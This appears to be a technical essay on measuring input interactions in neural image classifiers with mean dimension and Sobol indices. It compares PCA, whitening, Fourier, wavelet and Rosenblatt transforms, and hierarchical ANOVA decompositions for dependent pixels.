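Without jumps, the effect is smaller. Hoyt and Owen prove that if g never changes by more than C times the change in θᵀx, the mean dimension is at most C²/σ² for any direction and any number of inputs. For a ReLU this limit is 2.93, and the earlier calculation for a neuron with many small inputs gave a mean dimension of 1.47. A trained classifier has no jumps either, but where it is very confident, its output can change so steeply that the limit is too high to be useful.

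Some properties carry over from components to pixels. A linear function has a mean dimension of 1 in both. A polynomial of degree k in the pixels is also a polynomial of degree k in the components, so none of its terms involves more than k components and its mean dimension is at most k. If the components were independent, a mean dimension of 7.91 would prove that ResNet-101's loss is not a polynomial of degree seven or lower in the pixels. But it would not prove that any pixels interact, since the one-pixel threshold has a higher mean dimension in the components.

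This matters when comparing these results with those on noise images. Hoyt and Owen concluded that their digit classifier uses pixels "mostly one or two or three at a time". They varied independent pixels, so their conclusion does concern pixels, although "uses" should be read as "combines in interactions". For example, the average of all 784 pixels uses every one of them but has a mean dimension of 1. The estimates by Hahn and colleagues are also low, but they measure interactions between image-wide patterns. A network could have a low mean dimension in principal components and still have strong interactions among thousands of pixels, like the test for a bright photograph.

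### Carrying importances back to pixels

An analyst who has an index for every component might still hope to turn these into a heatmap of pixels. Linear functions show what stands in the way. Let the output be aᵀu, where u is the standardised image and a contains one weight per pixel. Writing w_j for the j-th eigenvector, the output in components is

(w₁ᵀa)z₁ + … + (w_dᵀa)z_d,

so component j contributes

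λ_j(w_jᵀa)²

to the variance. Dividing by the total gives its share.

When two pixels have a correlation of 0.95, the functions x₁ and x₂ both get component indices of 97.5 per cent for z₁ and 2.5 per cent for z₂. Each function depends only on its own pixel, so no formula that uses only these indices can produce the right heatmap for both. The indices use the square of w_jᵀa, which discards its sign, and the two functions differ only in that sign. With d components that all have non-zero coefficients, 2^d different sets of pixel weights give the same indices.

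If the analyst knows the signs as well, the weights are easy to recover, since a is the sum of (w_jᵀa)w_j over all components. But weights are not shares of the variance. To divide the variance of a component among the pixels, the analyst needs an extra rule, and PCA does not supply one. Two rules seem natural:

- Divide it in proportion to the squared entries of w_j, which add up to 1.
- Divide it in proportion to each pixel's part in the sum w_jᵀa, which is aᵢ times the i-th entry of w_j.

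They give very different answers for the same two pixels:

| Function | Squared entries: x₁, x₂ | Parts of the sum: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 50%, 50% | 100%, 0% |
| x₁ − ½x₂ | 50%, 50% | 175%, −75% |

Using squared entries always divides the credit equally between two pixels, even if the function ignores one of them. The other rule handles x₁ correctly but can give negative shares. Its credit for pixel i, summed over all components, is aᵢ times the covariance between that pixel and the output. These sums are the covariance shares discussed earlier for dependent inputs, which Hart and Gremaud found hard to interpret when negative. Converting the results back to pixels therefore brings back the problem of dividing credit among correlated pixels, which PCA was supposed to avoid.

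Nonlinear functions are harder still because they have no fixed weights, and an interaction between two components may not be an interaction between pixels. It is probably better to leave the indices unconverted and display each important component as an image with its index next to it, so that readers can see which pattern each index belongs to.

### Ties, standardising and different datasets

Components can be arbitrary for reasons other than limited data. *σ-PCA* (Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki, 2023) explains that PCA cannot separate components with equal variances, so it returns arbitrarily rotated axes for them. The sign of every component is also arbitrary, but reversing it doesn't change the effect of any swap.

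Near-ties in variance between components are likely in image data even with unlimited samples. If the correlation is about the same in every direction, a horizontal wave and a vertical wave of the same length have about the same variance. PCA might then return the two waves or two checkered mixtures of them. Kanavati and colleagues note that computed eigenvalues are never exactly equal in practice, so software may produce the same rotation every time. Getting the same mean dimension from a repeated calculation on the same images therefore does not show that the choice of axes is unimportant.

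Standardising the pixels before PCA can also change the result. Suppose two normal pixels have standard deviations of 2 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5. If the pixels are standardised, the components are the sum and difference of the standardised pixels, and the mean dimension of x₁x₂ is 1. If they aren't, the leading component gives more weight to the pixel with the larger standard deviation, and the mean dimension is 1.42. Both values are correct because the components are independent in each case. Hahn and colleagues' preprint doesn't mention standardising, which appears only in the code in Hahn's thesis, but anyone reproducing the results needs to know about it.

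Standardising can also hide a tie. In a sample of two independent pixels, the measured correlation is practically never exactly zero, so the standardised components are at 45 degrees and the mean dimension of x₁x₂ appears to be a stable 1. If the pixels have equal variances and the analyst doesn't standardise them, every angle is about equally likely in a large sample, and the mean dimension varies between 1 and 2 from one sample to the next.

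A comparison between networks trained on different datasets has a further problem, because each dataset has its own components. Even an identical function can then get different values. For two standard normal pixels, the mean dimension of x₁² in components is

1 + (1 − ρ²)/2,

which is 1.05 at a correlation of 0.95 and 1.38 at a correlation of 0.5. The function depends on one pixel in both cases, and only the images have changed. Hahn and colleagues avoided this problem by training all their image classifiers on CIFAR-10. To compare one of them with, say, a classifier of medical scans, an analyst could run both networks on the same images with the same inverse PCA layer, but at least one network would then be processing images unlike its training data.

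### The precedent from numerical integration

Financial mathematicians had used PCA in much the same way long before the inverse PCA layer, for a different purpose. The price of many financial contracts is an average over random paths of share prices or interest rates. A common model for these is Brownian motion, a path that changes by an independent normal amount at each step. To simulate d steps, the analyst converts d independent standard normal inputs into a path. Leobacher (2014), in *A short introduction to quasi-Monte Carlo option pricing*, describes three classical methods:

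- The forward construction uses one input for each step, in order.
- The Brownian bridge uses the first input to set the end of the path and the next to set the middle, then fills in the gaps.
- The PCA construction multiplies each input by the square root of an eigenvalue and adds up the eigenvectors of the path's covariance matrix in these amounts, which is what an inverse PCA layer does with rescaled components.

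*Fast Orthogonal transforms for pricing derivatives with quasi-Monte Carlo* (Irrgeher and Leobacher, 2015) shows that the methods for generating paths differ only by a rotation of the inputs. The paths have the same distribution under every method, so the average price is the same. But the rotation changes how the variance is divided among the inputs, and quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which use evenly spread points, tend to work best when a few inputs account for most of it.

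Caflisch, Morokoff and Owen (1997), in *Valuation of mortgage-backed securities using Brownian bridges to reduce effective dimension*, made this idea precise. One common version of the effective dimension is the smallest k for which the first k inputs, including the interactions among them, account for 99 per cent of the variance. We can work it out for the average height of a path with 360 steps:

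| Construction | Variance due to the first input | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.8% | 283 |
| Brownian bridge | 75% | 6 |
| PCA | 98.6% | 2 |

These are large improvements, but the average height is a linear function of the inputs, so its mean dimension is 1 with all three methods. This version of the effective dimension measures how many inputs matter, while the mean dimension measures how many interact. The fact that PCA lowers the effective dimension is therefore not evidence that it gives the right mean dimension.

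The mortgage problem that Caflisch and colleagues studied illustrates the difference. It has 360 inputs, one for each month's change in interest rates over thirty years. Owen (2000) recalls in *Assessing Linearity in High Dimensions* that the function looked highly nonlinear. But Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the values of each input evenly but ignores their combinations, worked better than some quasi-Monte Carlo methods. This implied that the function was nearly additive. On inspection it was also nearly linear, so its mean dimension must be close to 1 after any rotation.

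Later work showed that no construction is best for every function. *Conditional Quasi-Monte Carlo with Constrained Active Subspaces* reports that PCA and the Brownian bridge usually beat the forward construction for Asian options, whose value depends on an average price over time. But Wang and Sloan (2011), in *Quasi-Monte Carlo Methods in Financial Engineering*, cite examples by Papageorgiou in which the Brownian bridge performs badly. They also prove that if one construction is preferred for some contract, then every other construction is preferred for some contract too.

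Suppose that construction A turns the inputs x into the path Ax, and that the payoff f(Ax) is easy to integrate. For any other construction B, define a new payoff that multiplies the path by AB⁻¹ and then applies f. With construction B, the new payoff is f(AB⁻¹Bx) = f(Ax), the same easy function. A rotation by 45 degrees likewise turns the two-pixel function x₁x₂ into x₁² − x₂², apart from a constant factor.

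Researchers therefore began to choose the rotation to suit the function. Irrgeher and Leobacher fit a linear approximation to the function and rotate the inputs so that the approximation depends only on the first input. For an average share price, that input captured about 99 per cent or more of the variance. Wang and Sloan find the best construction for a simple contract and apply it to similar but harder contracts.

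Financial analysts can use a different rotation for every contract and judge it by the error alone, because an integral has the same value in all coordinates. The mean dimension changes with the rotation, so it has no fixed value to aim for. If an analyst chose a separate rotation for each network to minimize its interactions, every network would have different inputs, and comparing LeNet-5 with ResNet-101 would no longer compare interactions among the same patterns.

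## Would another transform serve better?

PCA is only one of many transforms that an analyst could fix in advance and use for every network. Take any invertible transform T, describe each image by z = T(x), and analyse

h(z) = g(T⁻¹(z)).

Because T⁻¹ undoes T, h gives every image the same output as g, so the output variance doesn't change. The inverse PCA layer of Hahn and colleagues is the case where T is PCA.

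*Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology* (Singh, Ha and colleagues, 2020) had already described this construction for any invertible T and named principal components as one option. If T loses information, the paper notes, an explanation may also need the part of the image that T⁻¹ fails to restore. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) describes inserting T and T⁻¹ together, which gives access to z between them without changing the network's calculations. The pair can go in front of the network or between any two of its layers.

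### Uncorrelated coordinates are not unique

The requirement that the coordinates be uncorrelated does not determine T. Let C be the covariance matrix of the standardised pixels, and let C^(−½) be the matrix with the same eigenvectors but with each eigenvalue λ replaced by 1/√λ. As Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015) explain in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, the matrix QC^(−½) produces uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1 for every orthogonal matrix Q, so there are infinitely many choices. For two pixels with a correlation of 0.95, three common ones are:

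- PCA, which uses the sum and the difference of the pixels.
- Sequential decorrelation, which analysts compute with a Cholesky factorisation. It keeps one pixel as it is and takes from the next only what the first does not predict, here x₂ − 0.95x₁.
- Symmetric decorrelation, or ZCA, which uses C^(−½) itself. Its coordinates are 2.59x₁ − 1.88x₂ and 2.59x₂ − 1.88x₁, so each is a pixel minus part of its neighbour.

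The edge detector x₁ − x₂ depends only on the second principal component. In sequential coordinates it is

x₁ − x₂ = 0.05x₁ − (x₂ − 0.95x₁),

and the two parts have variances of 0.0025 and 0.0975. The coordinate for x₁ therefore gets 2.5 per cent of the variance and the coordinate for x₂ gets 97.5 per cent. If the analyst starts with x₂ instead, the two pixels exchange these shares. Symmetric decorrelation divides the variance equally.

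| | PCA | Sequential, x₁ first | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares for x₁ − x₂ | 0%, 100% | 2.5%, 97.5% | 50%, 50% |
| Shares for x₁ | 97.5%, 2.5% | 100%, 0% | 66%, 34% |
| Mean dimension of x₁x₂ | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.53 |
| Mean dimension of x₁² − x₂² | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.00 |

If the pixels are normally distributed, the coordinates are independent in all three cases and every number in the table is correct. We therefore can't choose a transform based on independence alone.

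Kessy and colleagues choose between the transforms by what each one optimises. PCA concentrates as much of the original variables as possible in the first few coordinates, while symmetric decorrelation keeps each coordinate as similar as possible to the matching original variable. For general use they recommend these two, both applied to standardised variables. The code in Hahn's thesis computes the PCA transform on standardised variables, apart from the scale of each component.

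Symmetric decorrelation gives one coordinate per pixel, so an analyst could draw the results for an image as a heatmap, but the heatmap would be misleading. In the example, each coordinate has a correlation of 0.81 with its own pixel and 0.59 with the other one. If a function uses only x₁, the heatmap would therefore assign 34 per cent of the credit to the other pixel. This share approaches half as the correlation between the pixels approaches 1.

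Bethge's comparison showed that such transforms also leave about the same amount of dependence behind in photographs. A linear T is better chosen for how easily people can interpret its coordinates and how little computation it takes.

### Waves

The Fourier transform describes a signal as a sum of waves. The principal components of images are roughly such waves, so the transform gives nearly uncorrelated coordinates without estimating anything from the images. The fast Fourier transform also avoids the huge matrix that PCA must store for large photographs. The three colour channels would still be correlated, but a 3×3 rotation could remove most of this correlation.

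Fixed waves also avoid some of the arbitrariness of PCA. Each frequency has two coordinates, one for a cosine wave and one for a sine wave, and their variances are nearly equal, so PCA may return any mixture of the two. An analyst using the Fourier transform can swap both together as a single input, so the mixture no longer matters. Datasets with images of the same size have the same waves, but the mean dimension of a given function can still differ between them because it depends on how much each wave varies in the images.

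Vielhaben and colleagues tested Fourier coordinates on a task with a known answer. They generated signals of 2,560 time points from sine waves and noise, and trained a small network to recognise which of four frequencies were present, which it did with at least 99.7 per cent accuracy. They then used Layerwise Relevance Propagation (LRP) to trace each prediction back to the time points, and then to the Fourier coordinates. The relevance was spread almost evenly across the time points, so they could learn little from it there. In the Fourier coordinates, 94 per cent of the positive relevance fell on the correct frequencies, or 80 per cent when the signals contained much more noise.

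Their next experiment used recordings of spoken digits. They added noise to every recording of a zero and to no other digit, so that a network could learn to recognise the noise instead of the word. The trained network classified 98 per cent of noisy recordings as zeros, whatever the speaker had said. In the explanation over time, the only hint of this was some relevance before and after the word. In the explanation over frequencies, the relevance was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

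They also examined a network that sorts heartbeats in electrocardiograms into five types with 95.3 per cent accuracy. For 44.3 per cent of the test recordings, the most relevant frequency was zero, which is the average level of the signal. Cardiologists look at the shape and timing of the beat instead.

Singh and colleagues used Fourier coordinates to check a network that estimates how much matter the universe contains from simulated maps of its mass. Cosmologists wanted to know whether the network had learned physics or flaws in the simulation. It explained 92 per cent of the variance on 10,000 test maps. Its most important frequencies corresponded roughly to the size of galaxy clusters, which are known to be sensitive to the amount of matter. Importance declined at the finer scales, where the simulations lose detail. This is reassuring, although nobody knows the correct importance of each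 frequency for this network.

Singh and colleagues trained networks to detect whether one randomly chosen frequency was stronger than its median, so the most important frequency was known in advance. Their preferred attribution method, contextual decomposition, failed to rank that frequency first in 0.4 per cent of 500 simulated datasets, compared with about 4 per cent for three common alternatives. But the inputs were independent normal variables, whose Fourier coefficients are also independent, so the test does not cover the dependence that causes problems in photographs.

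All these experiments explain single predictions with methods that don't require independent inputs. They are good evidence that changing coordinates can make an explanation much easier to understand, but they don't show whether swapping Fourier coordinates would give a reliable mean dimension.

### Wavelets

A Fourier wave covers the whole image, so a Fourier coordinate has no location, like a principal component. Wavelets are small wave-like patterns that each have a position as well as a size. The discrete wavelet transform splits an image into a blurred version at half the resolution and the details that the blurring removed, sorted into horizontal, vertical and diagonal. It then repeats this on the blurred version. The transform is linear and invertible.

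Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution*, apply Fel and colleagues' random masks to wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. They divide an image's coefficients into a 28 by 28 grid of cells, convert the masked coefficients back into an image for each run, and estimate a total index for each cell as before. With N pairs of masks, an image takes 786N runs, or about 25,000 if N is 32.

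In a photograph of a fox, the ear contributed to the network's prediction at several scales, through details one or two pixels wide, such as the fur, and through its somewhat larger outline. Only the overall shape of the hind leg contributed. A pixel heatmap would have marked the ear and the leg without distinguishing fur from outline.

Kasmi and colleagues evaluated the method by removing random sets of features from 100 ImageNet photographs. The score is the correlation between the total importance of the removed features and the drop in the predicted probability, so higher is better:

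| Method | VGG16 | ResNet50 | MobileNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks on pixels | 0.095 | 0.108 | −0.036 | 0.013 |
| Masks on wavelet coefficients | 0.197 | 0.191 | 0.105 | 0.187 |
| Wavelet results added up by location | 0.016 | −0.037 | 0.020 | −0.016 |

The wavelet scores are higher for all four networks, but all the correlations are weak, and the comparison isn't quite fair. Removing a coarse wavelet coefficient damages a large part of the image, while removing a fine one has a barely visible effect, so a method can score well just by ranking coarse scales above fine ones. Kasmi and colleagues attribute the advantage to the importance of coarse scales. The last row supports this, because the scores fall to about zero when the results discard scale and keep only location.

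A faster version uses gradients instead of masks. In *One Wave To Explain Them All*, Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024) put the inverse wavelet transform in front of a network and calculated how the output responds to each coefficient. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they added features back in order of importance and recorded how quickly the predicted probability recovered. The wavelet version of Integrated Gradients scored 0.447, compared with 0.364 for the best pixel method. In the deletion test, where lower is better, it scored 0.049 against 0.113. On audio recordings, however, the wavelet methods had the worst deletion scores, at 0.25 or more, while the others ranged from 0.05 to 0.20.

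Both wavelet methods also showed that networks trained to resist small malicious changes to an image rely more on coarse scales than ordinary networks do. This agrees with earlier research that filtered frequencies out of images. *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (2024) applies the masking method to networks that detect rooftop solar panels.

The masks are independent whatever the image looks like, and the gradients don't require independence. Swapping wavelet coefficients between images would require it, but neighbouring coefficients are dependent because they share the local contrast. Wavelets could still have an advantage over PCA for large photographs. In Lyu and Simoncelli's measurements, dependence faded over about 32 pixels, so wavelet coefficients from distant parts of a photograph may be nearly independent, whereas principal components all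 respond to the contrast of the whole image. This would hardly help with CIFAR-10 photographs, which are only 32 pixels wide.

### Axes learned from the data

Kanavati and colleagues describe independent component analysis (ICA) as a rotation, a rescaling and another rotation. PCA provides the first rotation, the rescaling gives every component a variance of 1, and the last rotation is chosen to make the components as independent as possible.

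The last rotation can make a large difference. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent, each equal to −1 or 1 with equal probability. Because their variances are equal, PCA may return

a = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and b = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

instead. These are uncorrelated but clearly dependent, since exactly one of them is always zero. If an analyst swaps a between random data points, half of the results are impossible, with both coordinates zero or neither. The product s₁s₂ equals (a² − b²)/2, for which swaps of a and b estimate a mean dimension of 0.5. In the original coordinates, it is 2. ICA can find s₁ and s₂, apart from their order, sign and scale, provided that at most one of the independent sources is normally distributed.

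On photographs, however, ICA barely improved on other decorrelating transforms. It could still help when components have equal variance. Kanavati and colleagues propose a version of PCA that keeps the components in order of variance but uses independence to choose the axes among components with equal variance. If those components are normally distributed, even this method can't determine the axes.

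An analyst can also choose axes according to what the network responds to. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, do this at a layer inside the network. Let a now be the list of that layer's activations for an image, and let c contain the network's response to each of them, which an attribution method such as LRP supplies. Their principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) looks for the direction u of length 1 that maximises

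E[(uᵀa)(uᵀc)].

The solution is the leading eigenvector of the matrix E[acᵀ + caᵀ]. If c equals a, this becomes ordinary PCA without subtracting the means. Otherwise, PRCA can ignore a direction in which the activations vary a lot but to which the network does not respond.

To test PRCA, Chormai and colleagues kept a single direction of the activations, used it to rank patches of the image, and removed the patches in that order. A lower score means the network's output fell faster. For one version of VGG16, an older convolutional network, PRCA scored 5.36, PCA 7.92 and a random direction 9.28. PRCA also scored best in the five other settings, although for a network that recognises places it scored 3.80 against PCA's 3.89, a difference well within the error. The direction in which activations vary most can therefore be a poor guide to what a network uses.

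Their other method divides the activations into several subspaces, each with its own heatmap. For a photograph of a basketball game, four subspaces roughly matched the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. These are much easier to understand than a wave of light and dark.

However, the axes are unsuitable for estimating a mean dimension. They are orthogonal, but the coordinates along them can be correlated because the axes are eigenvectors of a matrix other than the covariance matrix. The variance formula would then include covariances again. The axes also differ between networks and even between classes, so LeNet-5 and ResNet-101 would again have different inputs.

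### Exact independence

There is a transform that makes the coordinates exactly independent, not just uncorrelated. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, describe the Rosenblatt transformation, which for continuous inputs is

u₁ = F₁(x₁), u₂ = F₂(x₂ | x₁), u₃ = F₃(x₃ | x₁, x₂), …

Here F₂(x₂ | x₁) is the probability, given x₁, that the second input is no larger than x₂, and the later functions are defined in the same way. For any value of x₁, u₂ is uniform between 0 and 1, so it is independent of x₁. Likewise, each later coordinate is independent of those before it. As Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque note, the functional ANOVA of the transformed function is therefore unique. For normally distributed pixels, the transform decorrelates the pixels sequentially and rescales each coordinate.

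The order of the inputs matters here too, and d inputs have d! possible orders. Iooss and Prieur report a solution by Mara and others, which places each input first in one order and last in another. An input placed first gets credit for everything it predicts, including through its dependence on other inputs, while an input placed last gets credit only for what the others can't predict. Each position has a first-order and a total index, so every input gets four numbers.

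For a linear function of normal inputs, the two indices at each position are equal. Suppose a network computes x₁ and ignores x₂, and the two have a correlation of 0.95:

| | Placed first | Placed last |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ (used) | 100% | 9.75% |
| x₂ (ignored) | 90.25% | 0% |

These numbers correctly show that x₂ predicts most of the output but adds nothing once x₁ is known. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) uses the same four indices to study algorithmic fairness, where it matters whether a sensitive feature influences a decision directly or through other features.

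A drawback of exact independence is that the mean dimension can depend on which input the analyst starts with. Let x₁ and e be independent standard normal variables, and let x₂ = x₁e. Then x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated but dependent, since x₂ tends to be large in magnitude when x₁ is. Consider the function that returns x₂. If the analyst starts with x₁, the independent coordinates are x₁ and x₂/|x₁|, apart from rescaling. The function is then |x₁| times the second coordinate, and its mean dimension is about 1.36. If the analyst starts with x₂, the function depends on a single coordinate and has a mean dimension of 1. The interaction that appears when the analyst starts with x₁ comes entirely from the data, because the function only copies one input. Swapping uncorrelated coordinates would give a mean dimension of 1 in either order, as it does for every linear function.

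The Rosenblatt transformation is also hard to compute. Transforming the last pixel value of a CIFAR-10 photograph requires its conditional distribution given the other 3,071, and it takes 3,072 orders for every value to come first in one order and last in another. Some generative models predict each pixel value from the ones before it, so they could supply approximate distributions, but only for the order they were trained on.

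In *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples*, Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub (2023) convert each input separately into a normal variable, assume the converted inputs are jointly normal, and decorrelate them in sequence with a Cholesky factorisation. This shortcut for engineering problems needs only each input's distribution and the covariances, and it works for any order of the inputs. They can then calculate the indices for every order from a single set of simulated failures.

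This shortcut would not help with photographs. In the earlier example of two components with a shared scale, the covariance is zero, so the method would treat the components as already independent and would not remove the dependence between their magnitudes.

A normalizing flow is a more flexible alternative to PCA. It is an invertible neural network trained to turn images into independent standard normal coordinates. With perfect training, an analyst could swap any coordinate, run the flow backwards and get an image with the same distribution as the real ones. In practice, a flow only approximates this, and each dataset needs its own flow to be trained and tested.

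Even a perfect flow would not determine which coordinates to use, because rotating independent standard normal variables gives new variables that are also independent and standard normal, and the mean dimension changes with the rotation. A flow's coordinates are also harder to interpret than principal components, because the effect of changing one depends on all the others, whereas each coordinate in a linear transform adds a fixed pattern to the image that the analyst can draw.

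### Training a network on the new coordinates

If a network's inputs are principal components from the start, the analyst can swap them without adding a layer. Nguyen and colleagues compared such networks with PCsInit, their method of using the eigenvectors only as starting weights. They tested five-layer networks, mainly on small tables of data such as medical measurements. PCsInit was generally at least as accurate as training on components, with the clearest gains on datasets that had more features than samples.

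The main argument given for PCsInit is that it makes explanations more direct. When a network is trained on principal components, Shapley values show which components matter, and the user has to translate those values to learn about the original features. In a heart disease dataset, for example, one feature could contribute through several components, with different values in each. With PCsInit, the user calculates Shapley values for the original features directly.

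This is more convenient, but the features are correlated again, so the analyst must again decide whether to take the other features into account when drawing the missing ones. Nguyen and colleagues compare how easy the explanations are to read, not whether they are correct. They also say that PCsInit may not suit convolutional networks, because PCA can discard spatial information. This limitation would apply to the image classifiers that Hahn and colleagues studied.

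*Efficient Deep Learning with Decorrelated Backpropagation* (Dalm, Offergeld and colleagues, 2024) decorrelates the inputs of every layer in a convolutional network to train it faster. Symmetric decorrelation of whole layers at every training step would have required far too much computation, so the method learns the decorrelating matrices gradually and applies them only within small patches. A ResNet-18 trained this way on ImageNet reached its best test accuracy of 55.2 per cent in 2.3 hours, while ordinary training took 3.7 hours to reach 54.1 per cent. An analyst could swap the decorrelated values inside such a network, but neighbouring patches overlap, so a swap in one patch would give conflicting values for the pixels it shares with the next.

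### Trying several transforms on the same networks

An analyst can try several transforms on an existing network. Hahn and colleagues could repeat their comparison with Fourier coordinates and with symmetric decorrelation. They would only need to change the layer in front of each network. At the speeds reported in Hahn's thesis, estimates for LeNet-5, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121 would take about ten hours per transform on one graphics card.

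If ResNet-101 had the highest mean dimension and LeNet-5 the lowest under PCA, symmetric decorrelation and a Fourier transform, the ranking would probably not result from PCA's choice of axes. Symmetric decorrelation would be the most informative addition because its coordinates are the most similar to pixels. Fourier waves are so similar to principal components that agreement between those two would add little evidence. However, all three transforms leave the shared contrast of photographs in place, so a bias from that source could produce the same wrong ranking under each of them.

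## Can dependence be handled without changing the inputs?

All the transforms so far replace the pixels with other coordinates, so the results describe those coordinates. An analyst can also keep the pixels and change the rule that divides the variance among them. We can compare such rules on a network with two standard normal inputs, x₁ and x₂, whose correlation is 0.95. The network computes g = x₁ and does not use x₂. Unlike the exact copy used earlier, x₂ can now differ slightly from x₁.

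### Redrawing inputs from conditional distributions

The most direct approach keeps the first-order and total indices and estimates them by conditional sampling. Kucherenko, Tarantola and Annoni did this in a 2012 paper, which Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque list among the extensions of Sobol indices to dependent inputs.

In the test case, the total indices are 1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and the first-order indices are 1 for x₁ and 0.90 for x₂. The Rosenblatt transformation gave the same four numbers for this function.

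Il Idrissi and colleagues describe an algorithm that needs only a dataset, not a model of the conditional distributions. It finds data points that nearly agree on the known inputs and measures how much the output varies among them. This can work when few inputs are known, but not when the known inputs are all the pixels of a photograph except one. Their applications, a river flood model and an epidemiological model of COVID-19, have far fewer inputs than a photograph.

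### A weaker kind of orthogonality

Another approach changes the decomposition itself. Giles Hooker proposed it in 2007, building on work by Stone from 1994. In the ordinary functional ANOVA, all terms are uncorrelated. Hooker required only hierarchical orthogonality, which means that each term is uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own inputs. The interaction g₁₂ must be uncorrelated with any function of x₁ alone or x₂ alone, but g₁ and g₂ may be correlated. If the inputs are independent, the result is the ordinary functional ANOVA.

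The new rule removes the false interaction that appeared earlier in the sum x₁ + x₂. The sum's terms are now x₁ and x₂. In the test case, the term for x₁ is the whole function and the term for x₂ is zero.

For two inputs, Chastaing and colleagues find the terms by alternating between them. They subtract the current g₂ from g and average the rest given x₁ to get a new g₁, then do the same for g₂, and repeat. Strong correlation slows convergence. If the analyst starts the test case with x₂, the first estimate of g₂ is 0.95x₂ instead of 0. Each round multiplies the error by 0.9025, so it takes 45 more rounds to fall to 1 per cent of its initial size.

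Because terms can still be correlated, the index of a set u includes covariances:

Sᵤ = (Var(gᵤ) + Σ Cov(gᵤ, gᵥ)) / σ²,

where the sum runs over all sets v that neither contain u nor lie within it. These indices always add up to 1. In the test case they are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the network's only real input gets all the credit.

For a linear function, these indices equal the covariance shares calculated earlier, so they can be negative. Il Idrissi and colleagues (2021) say this limits the indices' practical use.

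An index can also be zero for an input that the network uses. For x₁ − 0.95x₂, the variance part of the index for x₂ is 9.26 and the covariance part is −9.26. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2013) call this a perfect compensation in *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables*. Interpreting the two parts separately, as they do, would show that x₂ matters here, but they consider the effect of this split on an analyst's conclusions an open problem.

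### Interactions under the new rule

The new rule can turn an apparent interaction into a sum. For the product of two pixels with a correlation of 0.95, the decomposition is

x₁x₂ = 0.95 + 0.499(x₁² − 1) + 0.499(x₂² − 1) + g₁₂,

and g₁₂ accounts for only 0.3 per cent of the variance. This is reasonable because the pixels are nearly equal, so their product is nearly the average of their squares. If we weight the size of each set by its index, the mean dimension is 1.003. For the edge detector x₁ − x₂ it is exactly 1, whereas single-pixel swaps gave 2 for the product and 20 for the edge detector.

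With three or more inputs, the mean dimension can again fall outside its permitted range. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and equal to −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let x₃ equal their product 95 per cent of the time and its negative otherwise. The function 2x₃ − x₁x₂ has an index of 1.57 for x₃ and −0.57 for the pair x₁ and x₂. Its mean dimension is 1.57 − 2 · 0.57 = 0.43, below the minimum of 1. The hierarchical decomposition handles the earlier two-pixel examples correctly but does not guarantee a meaningful average interaction size.

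### When the decomposition exists

Chastaing and colleagues prove that the decomposition exists and is unique if the joint density satisfies

p(x) ≥ M · p(xᵤ) · p(x₋ᵤ)

for some M above zero and every division of the inputs into two groups, u and the rest. In other words, a combination of values can be rarer than it would be if the groups were independent, but only by a limited factor.

Two correlated normal inputs don't meet this condition. At a correlation of 0.95, the values 3 and −3 occur together about 10⁻⁷⁴ times as often as they would with independent inputs, and the ratio keeps falling for larger values of opposite sign. Chastaing and colleagues instead use mixtures of correlated and independent normal inputs in their numerical examples, which have two to four inputs. For x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, samples of 1,000 points gave average indices of 0.42, 0.41 and 0.17, compared with exact values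 of 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22. The classical Sobol indices added up to 1.7.

*Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) proves that the decomposition exists and is unique under two other conditions. The first is that no set of inputs completely determines an input outside it. The second limits how strongly functions of different sets of inputs can be correlated after removing what their shared inputs explain. The matrix with ones on its diagonal and the negatives of these maximum correlations elsewhere must be positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive.

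Two normal inputs meet these conditions at any correlation strictly between −1 and 1, so the theorem covers the test case. Three normal inputs do not meet them if all their pairwise correlations are 0.5 or more. At 0.5, the part of the matrix for single inputs has rows such as (1, −0.5, −0.5), which sum to zero, so one eigenvalue is zero. The correlations between three neighbouring pixels are far above 0.5. A decomposition may still exist for them, because the conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary.

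The 2023 paper also proposes separate indices for interaction and dependence. The interaction indices are the ordinary Sobol indices of the same function with independent inputs. In the test case, they are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The dependence index compares an input's term in the decomposition with the function of that input that best predicts the output. It is 0 for x₁ and 0.90 for x₂. Together, the two indices correctly show that the network does not use x₂, but that x₂ still predicts its output. For an image classifier, however, computing the interaction indices would require running the network on images with independent pixels, which look like noise.

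### From existence to calculation

The 2023 paper solved only the case of two binary inputs explicitly and left estimation as a challenge. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, then found an explicit solution for any number of binary inputs. If each input is −1 or 1, their building block for a set u is

ψᵤ(x) = (product of the inputs in u) / (2^|u| · p(xᵤ)),

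where p(xᵤ) is the probability of that combination of values. Dividing by this probability produces the hierarchical orthogonality. To see why, average ψᵤ times any function of a smaller subset of u. The probabilities cancel, which leaves an equally weighted sum over all combinations. At least one input in u now appears only in the product, so its positive and negative values cancel and the sum is zero.

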